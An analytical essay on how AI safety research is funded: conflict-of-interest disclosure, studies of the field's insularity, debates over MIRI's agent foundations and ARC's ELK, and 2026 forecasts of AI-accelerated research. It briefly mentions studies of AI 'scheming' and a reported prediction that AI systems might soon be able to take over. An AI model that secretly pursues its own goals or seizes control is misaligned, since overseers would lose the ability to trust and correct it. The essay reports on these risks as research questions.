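
### What funders ask people to disclose

Karnofsky argued in 2016 that asking friends to step aside would deprive a funder of too much good advice. Open Philanthropy relied on disclosure instead. When it stopped routinely publishing personal ties in August 2017, it also removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant. Its main reason was that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees.

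A grantee may reasonably not want a funder to publish whom she is dating. But if a grant page mentions no relationship, a reader can't tell whether none existed, the funder left it out, or the funder published it and later deleted it. Open Philanthropy could have protected privacy by stating only that a conflict existed and how the organization had handled it.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* describes stricter internal rules. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list, updated at least once a year, of relationships that could affect their work, including family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team then recommends a remedy. Staff may have to disclose the relationship to the people approving the grant, have an independent reviewer assess the grant, or withdraw from the investigation. The policy also discourages staff from joining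 grantees' boards, as Karnofsky did at OpenAI, and suggests attending board meetings as an observer instead.

An employee married to an applicant, for example, would have to disclose the marriage before investigating a grant to that applicant. Outsiders would not normally learn how Coefficient responded, and they can't tell how often it uses each remedy. Coefficient could report yearly totals for each remedy without naming anyone.

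How a conflict of interest is handled depends partly on whether there are reasonable alternative reviewers. This is sensible in global health, where a funder can easily find another expert, but it gives the least protection in fields like agent foundations, where almost everyone qualified to review a proposal knows the applicant.

*Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund* relies more on disclosure than on recusal. The fund's managers expected to give a significant share of their grants to people or organisations they already knew, so they decided that few conflicts should block a grant or force a manager to withdraw completely. Instead, they wanted to be very open about conflicts so that donors could discount recommendations themselves. This works only for public grants, and some recipients have since asked the fund not to report theirs.

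Conflict-of-interest rules cover relationships between particular people. They would apply to a grant officer who funds her brother, but not to one who funds a stranger because they both picked up the same assumptions from the same forum.

### Studies of the community

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four places where the community maintains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize contests. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student may join a university group, read the forums, choose a job based on advice there, and then write research for the same readers.

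This is a plausible account of the selection effect. But Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community without examining parallel ones in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, a small branch of pure mathematics. Any discipline with its own journals, summer schools and prizes would partly fit the description. AI safety differs mainly in that the same few donors pay for much of the recruiting, the research and the prizes.

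Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed each paper and each author as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed. They then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

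| | Observed | If labels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Links that stay within safety or within ethics | 83.1% | About 51% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

The 51% is a calculation from the numbers of safety and ethics authors, and the other figures are Roytburg and Miller's.

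Safety and ethics researchers clearly prefer to collaborate within their own group. The gap is narrower than the first row suggests, though, because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network are mixed. The published percentages are consistent with one another if the calculation leaves out links to mixed authors or assigns each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few authors connect the two groups, but the third row shows that this would be nearly as true with random labels. It mostly reflects a few people writing a great many papers.

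The study is less informative about philanthropically funded theorists. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and conference proceedings don't include forum posts, so the network may omit people who publish mainly in those places. Researchers can also work separately from ethics researchers without being cut off from machine learning. A better test of insularity would be to count how often the advisors, grant officers and recipients involved in one funder's public grants had worked or published together.

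*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a 2026 sociology conference, is more favourable. It maps collaborations in a selected set of AI safety publications and finds that people with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. It treats AI safety as a "trading zone" between fields. Both accounts can be true, since members of a community can work in many institutions and still share the same premises. Ahmed and colleagues similarly describe the community's members as spread across industry, universities and policy organisations.

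Another study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), looked for outside checks on ten alignment papers. None of the papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though with such a small sample, the true share that do could be as high as 28%. Replications also usually come after publication, so this measure mostly shows whether researchers arranged an outside check beforehand. Navaie coded the papers alone, had no comparison group from mainstream machine learning, and proposes a code of practice that would require such checks. Nine of the ten papers had a substantive discussion of their limitations or remaining risks.

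### Criticism from people who work on AI safety

Some sharp criticism comes from people who share the field's concerns. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. Transformer lists the reasons they had given him: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason makes insularity sound almost like an advantage. Researchers who assume that all their useful readers are colleagues are unlikely to discover others, though a conference paper would add little if they were right.

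Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability partly on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a topic's popularity is poor evidence of its promise, because many of the people working on it followed the same few opinions. Researchers in natural language processing say that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. Transformer reports both complaints without measuring either. An outsider could test the second fairly easily by checking whether the methods in a sample of interpretability papers had already been published.

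In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language in the 1970s, when some scientists saw more language in apes' signing than was there. They noted that most of the scheming papers were written by a small, overlapping set of authors from a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. These critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it. Their warning applies even more to theoretical work, where a sceptic has no experiment to repeat.

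Insularity also damages the field's relations with outsiders. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers, the most likely independent reviewers, more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with MIRI. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", so some of the isolation was the academics' choice.

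### How well the replies hold up

The field's defenders say that outsiders weren't available, because for years few other people had thought about the problem. Open Philanthropy's struggle to find qualified outside reviewers in 2016 supports this. The shortage explains why funders, reviewers and researchers were so close, but donors should still discount approvals that come from a group of friends.

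Knowing people also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" when he already knows the person. That is a good reason for a four-person team to hire acquaintances, but a worse one for a large funder, which has the resources to investigate strangers and will keep missing good ones if it doesn't.

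Insiders also disagree a great deal. Open Philanthropy's advisors doubted MIRI's agenda, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team and ARC drew opposite conclusions about the same kind of research. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the alignment researchers surveyed generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment or covered the plausible approaches well. Their answers suggest that they don't simply approve of whatever their friends do.

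The evidence goes against the crude charge that insiders simply praise one another. It doesn't rule out the subtler charge, because the disagreements are mostly about which research would help, among people who agree that the problem is real and urgent. The same survey found that respondents predicted the community's overall opinion of different research directions very accurately, so they know each other's views well even when they disagree. Because the respondents had already chosen the field, the survey can't show whether a well-informed sceptic would accept the field's premises.

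The claim that outsiders can judge a result's difficulty but not its importance for safety is harder to assess. The 2016 review can't settle it, because only the advisors judged relevance. But some of that judgment required no special knowledge of alignment. Many machine learning researchers could have assessed, for example, whether real AI systems are likely to prove theorems about themselves. A funder could test the claim cheaply by giving several outside experts a written case for an agenda's relevance and comparing their objections with those of its own advisors.

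Links with universities have grown. Roytburg and Miller counted 510 conference papers on safety or ethics in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, though conferences grew too. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Critics and insiders can both overlook an older academic literature. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews peer-reviewed work, identifies large clusters on reliability, trust and adversarial training, and presents them as a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety.

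Academic referees have shared interests too. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what mainstream computer science papers can say. A funder that looks for reviewers outside the safety community may therefore find people who depend on AI companies. It would still gain something, because their biases would be different.

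Most of the academic growth is in experimental topics, such as adversarial training and tests of language models, and a funder of that work can now find reviewers who have never met the applicant. Academic work on agent foundations has grown much less. Some researchers at the new universities could check its proofs, and the Alignment Journal plans to pay such researchers to do this. But to learn whether the new Resolution team's work matters, a funder would still mostly have to ask its members' former colleagues.

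## Whether slow progress counts against an agenda

Donors who can't get an independent opinion on whether a line of research matters can still look at what it has achieved. MIRI took up agent foundations in 2013 and ARC posed the ELK problem in 2021, and nobody has solved either. Critics say this is a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Defenders answer that progress on hard problems is slow when few people work on them.

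### Little to show and nothing in use

Critics expect a good theory to become useful while people are still building it. Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey looked for such uses in his 2017 essay on highly reliable agent design, and found no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest existing theories are AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful inspiration, but he thought MIRI was claiming much more than that for its own work.

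The forum essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar complaint about ARC's work on heuristic arguments. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and predicts the same for alignment. ARC has since partly addressed this by setting measurable targets, though its best results are still for untrained networks.

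The complaint about slow progress gets stronger with time. A lack of applications meant little in 2014, a year after MIRI had started, but by 2024 MIRI's own leaders had too little hope in the work to keep supporting it.

### Hard questions with few people on them

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares asked whether about a dozen research plans addressed the problem he considered central. He expects that AI systems will at some point become far more capable in many new areas, but that the training that made them behave well will not carry over. He thought most of the plans ignored this problem or assumed it away. In the preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he said he did not consider alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He was pessimistic largely because he saw almost nobody working on the parts he considered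 unavoidable.

Soares estimated that three to six people were doing the kind of theory that MIRI supported, and he expected them to need a century at the pace of the previous decade. If his numbers are right, the world's effort over that decade came to only 30 to 60 person-years, about what a laboratory of fifty people does in one year. Nobody would abandon an important scientific question because one laboratory had failed to answer it in a year.

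John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), tries to explain why so few people work on such questions. He starts with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He then imagines two new researchers on short grants. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, another approach to alignment, and produces small but tangible results. Bob carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is producing something, though it is very hard to measure whether his work makes anyone safer.

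If this happens throughout a field, most of its researchers will end up working on easy questions, whether or not those are the important ones. Wentworth adds that individuals also turn away from hard problems on their own. A newcomer glimpses the hard version of a problem, can't see where to start, goes back to something easier, and later comes up with a reason for doing so.

This is a good reason not to compare agent foundations with more productive subjects by counting results. It can also be used to excuse a bad agenda, because a group stuck on an important problem and a group stuck on a meaningless one both produce nothing. Wentworth doesn't treat a lack of progress as a good sign. In his story, Alice is right to stop, and his remedy is to recruit people who can make progress, which he thinks takes roughly the ability of a physics postdoc. By his standard, a funder should ask whether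 a stalled group has found anywhere to start.

Soares and Wentworth also disagree about which problems people are neglecting. Wentworth uses ELK as his example of a hard question that newcomers flinch from. Soares puts it among the plans that miss the hard part, because he expects a reporter trained alongside an AI system to lose its ability to interpret the system just as the system's abilities start to grow rapidly. Their arguments about neglect therefore don't settle whether a funder should support ARC's work on ELK.

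Wentworth says he takes the field's preference for easy questions as given, so his essay explains the pattern without showing that it exists. He also has an interest in the conclusion, since he is one of the theorists the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended money for. One later reviewer on LessWrong thought much of what he criticises was a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. Another found his account of the field insightful, but thought researchers could do great work by following their curiosity without trying to solve the whole problem.

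Neglect can also be evidence against an agenda, because capable people who looked at a question and dropped it may have had good reasons. Dewey took this possibility seriously in his essay, which is the fullest assessment of agent foundations that anyone at a funder has published.

### Dewey's 10%

Dewey first made the best case he could for highly reliable agent design. On this argument, people won't be able to intervene in many plausible kinds of advanced AI once the system is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason and decide, they will probably make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they should understand the subject deeply before they build anything. Dewey compared this to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths nobody could have predicted, as in the work of Faraday and Maxwell.

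Soares, replying under the essay, explained what he meant by a small mistake with an example from the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security holes. He added that he didn't expect a safe AI system to be free of bugs, and that an early failure would most likely just mean that the system didn't work.

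Dewey agreed that current theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that the research would help much and gave rough probabilities, two of them with question marks.

| Claim | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| The theory will apply to early advanced AI systems | 25% |
| Other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, is more promising | 75% |
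| A mature theory would significantly help, if people did little other alignment research | 20% |
| A mature theory would significantly help, given the other research | 10% |

He used "learning to reason from humans" to mean training a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took mainly from Paul Christiano. Such a system wouldn't need to understand perfectly what people want, because even with a vague understanding it would know that its user doesn't want to die, and it could ask about the rest.

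Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work, even among those he considered thoughtful about the risks. Poor communication could explain this, but other ideas MIRI had promoted, such as corrigibility, had won over prominent researchers. However, a few philosophers who had seriously studied MIRI's decision theory persuaded him that it was a significant step forward, yet it had won far fewer supporters in philosophy than he would have expected, so he believed a field could overlook good work from MIRI. He didn't think this was likely to have happened with agent design, because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied it and been impressed by it.

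For a hits-based funder, 10% is a high probability. Dewey was excited to support some of the work because hardly anyone else would, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to keep gathering evidence. He was ambivalent about funding its growth, partly because the work attracted few new people to the field. He also wrote that it would be wrong to give MIRI's views as little as a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

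Dewey's 10% applies only if the theory reaches maturity, and slow progress can lower the chance that it does so in time. If a funder thinks that chance is 30%, the chance that the theory significantly helps is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If she thinks it is 5%, the chance of significant help falls to 0.5%. Dewey gave no estimate of the chance that the theory matures in time.

### Badly explained or not worth much?

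Owen Cotton-Barratt argued with one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers in the comments on his post about donating to MIRI. He had found it "bemusingly unfair" to compare MIRI's output to an unsupervised graduate student's. He said he would be ecstatic if he told a bright student to work on AI safety and came back one to three years later to find something like MIRI's work. He thought the funder had measured how impressive the theorems were instead of whether MIRI was building a useful theory.

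The reviewer answered that he and others cared a lot about theory-building, and quoted the outside reviews as evidence. One had asked why the conditions in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones. Another had said of the paper on unbounded delays that if the algorithm predicts only one type of computation, it isn't clear why the delays should matter in the long run, and that if it predicts several types, it needs some information to tell them apart, which the paper doesn't give it. These objections concern the theory's definitions, and a reviewer who only checked proofs would not have raised them.

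Cotton-Barratt conceded most of this. He said the disagreement came down to whether MIRI was doing useful work and explaining it badly, or not doing useful work. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI couldn't explain the value of its work clearly, the work might not have much value.

A funder can test whether a good case for MIRI's research exists by paying someone sympathetic and capable to make it in MIRI's place. Dewey's team came close to doing this when they put a lot of work into drafting more detailed arguments for the research. The drafts didn't seem to capture MIRI's views and didn't persuade the team, so Dewey fell back on the simple argument in his essay. This is moderately strong evidence against the research, since a good case may not exist if sympathetic people worked that hard and couldn't write one. A better test would have used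 a writer who already believed in the research.

### What a lukewarm review is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a lukewarm review if MIRI's warning was nearly right and reviewers would have been unimpressed either way. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group has made real progress. A review has a 60% chance of being lukewarm if it has, and a 70% chance if it hasn't. After one lukewarm review, the probability of real progress is

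(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 46%

One lukewarm review lowers the funder's belief that the agenda is making real progress from 50% to 46%. She would need fifteen such reviews, all independent, to bring her belief below 10%. If she found reviewers who understood the work well enough to be lukewarm about only 30% of real progress, and still lukewarm about 70% of the rest, a single lukewarm review would take her from 50% to 30%. She should therefore spend her money on helping a few reviewers understand the work, not on more reviews of the same kind.

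Dewey thought the 2016 reviewers had understood a good deal. Their descriptions of the papers seemed thoughtful and mostly accurate, and some reviewers praised the theorem-proving paper, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had just disliked MIRI's style. He was moderately confident of this for the outside reviewers and much more confident for the technical advisors, whom he knew well. If he was right, the 60% and 70% should be further apart, and the poor reviews should count for more than MIRI thought.

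Experts' enthusiasm should be interpreted with the same care. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of loving good work and a 10% chance of loving work that isn't good.

| What the funder learns | Chance if the work is good | Chance if it isn't | Belief that it is good, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks one expert, who loves it | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| She hears that at least one of ten experts loves it | 97% | 65% | 60% |
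| She asks ten experts, and exactly one loves it | 12% | 39% | 24% |

In the last row, the chance of exactly one enthusiast is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.12 if the work is good and 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 if it isn't. The probability that the work is good is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.39) ≈ 24%. The same enthusiastic review can raise or lower her opinion of the work, depending on how many people she asked and whether she knows what the others thought.

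The table doesn't exactly fit the review behind Open Philanthropy's larger grant in 2017, because the enthusiastic reviewer had read the logical induction paper and most of the earlier reviewers had read other papers.

The last row also depends on how often good theory impresses experts. If only 15% of experts love good theoretical work and 5% love bad work, finding exactly one enthusiast among ten leaves the funder about 52% confident that the work is good, almost where she started. Dewey's experience with decision theory suggests that such low rates are possible. A funder who expects rates this low can't learn much from reviews, favourable or not, and has to wait for results.

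### Halfway through the advisors' twenty years

Open Philanthropy's advisors agreed in 2016 that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that time has passed, and many forecasters now expect transformative AI well before 2036.

The evidence that moved them most came from METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. People still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How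 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real gains.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives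 superintelligence within a year. Christiano predicted that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour neat tasks a computer can mark, and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than forecast. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released as much detail, so his findings and METR's could both be right about different companies.

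The case for agent foundations has weakened since 2017, however this dispute is settled. Much of Dewey's 25% rested on the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of the time, but the systems that now worry forecasters developed directly from it. There is also less time. Suppose a funder used to give the theory a 30% chance of maturing in time, which, multiplied by Dewey's 10%, made a 3% chance of significant help. If she now sees an 80% chance that AI will transform the world before any such theory can mature, she has to multiply that 3% by the remaining 20%, which gives 0.6%. Even Soares's fifty researchers wouldn't make much difference, because if progress grew in proportion to their number, his century would still only shrink to between 6 and 12 years.

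The opposing argument is that researchers should still prepare for the remaining 20%. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than there may be, but also if it assumes that everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. If Naam is right, or if governments agree to the pause that Christiano and Lifland and colleagues want, researchers will have years in which a better theory could help, and they will benefit if somebody has kept working on the subject. In his exchange with the reviewer, Cotton-Barratt argued that theory about systems much more powerful than today's is hard to ground in evidence, but that somebody has to do it early if later work is going to rely on it.

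Together these arguments support giving most new money to work that could matter within a few years, while keeping a small, steady budget for theory that needs decades. They support keeping the theory budget because a few salaries cost little compared with what the field now spends, and a team that disperses is hard to reassemble.

### If AI systems can do the research

Shorter timelines would matter less if AI systems could also speed up the theory. Some people conclude that funders should wait, since in a few years AI might do a decade of today's work in a month. Much of the industry already pays for research on using AI to align later AI, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists under the heading "make-AI-solve-it". Wentworth considers the hope that later systems will solve the hard part one of the excuses people make for avoiding it.

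*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a forum post, objects that an AI assistant that speeds up alignment research would also speed up the rest of the company. Suppose a theory needs 30 more years and dangerous AI needs 10. If AI doubles the speed of both, the theory takes 15 years and dangerous AI takes 5, so the theory still comes too late. To finish in time, alignment research would have to speed up more than three times as much as everything else. The post argues that it is more likely to speed up less, because building an aligned system is probably harder than building an unaligned one. Lifland and colleagues add that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so they might be relying on a system they can't trust.

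AI research tools also help most with theory whose answers a computer can check, such as formal proofs. In late 2026 Inc. Russia reported that a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in more than 17 million lines of Lean. Independent technical checks had succeeded, but the institute that offers a prize for the problem had not yet accepted it as solved. According to the report, the new bottleneck is that people have to check and interpret far more results than before.

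A funder of long-horizon theory could pay people to turn vague questions into precise ones, as ARC did when it set out to match sampling. If AI systems can do the proofs, a researcher who poses a good question will achieve more than she could alone. Agent foundations would gain less than ARC, because agent foundations researchers have struggled to say what would count as an answer.

Cheap AI research would also test the defence from neglect. If agent foundations has moved slowly only because three to six people worked on it, AI work equivalent to several hundred person-years should produce clear progress, at least on the problems researchers have already stated precisely. If that work produced only correct theorems that nobody could use, neglect would no longer be a good explanation for the lack of results.
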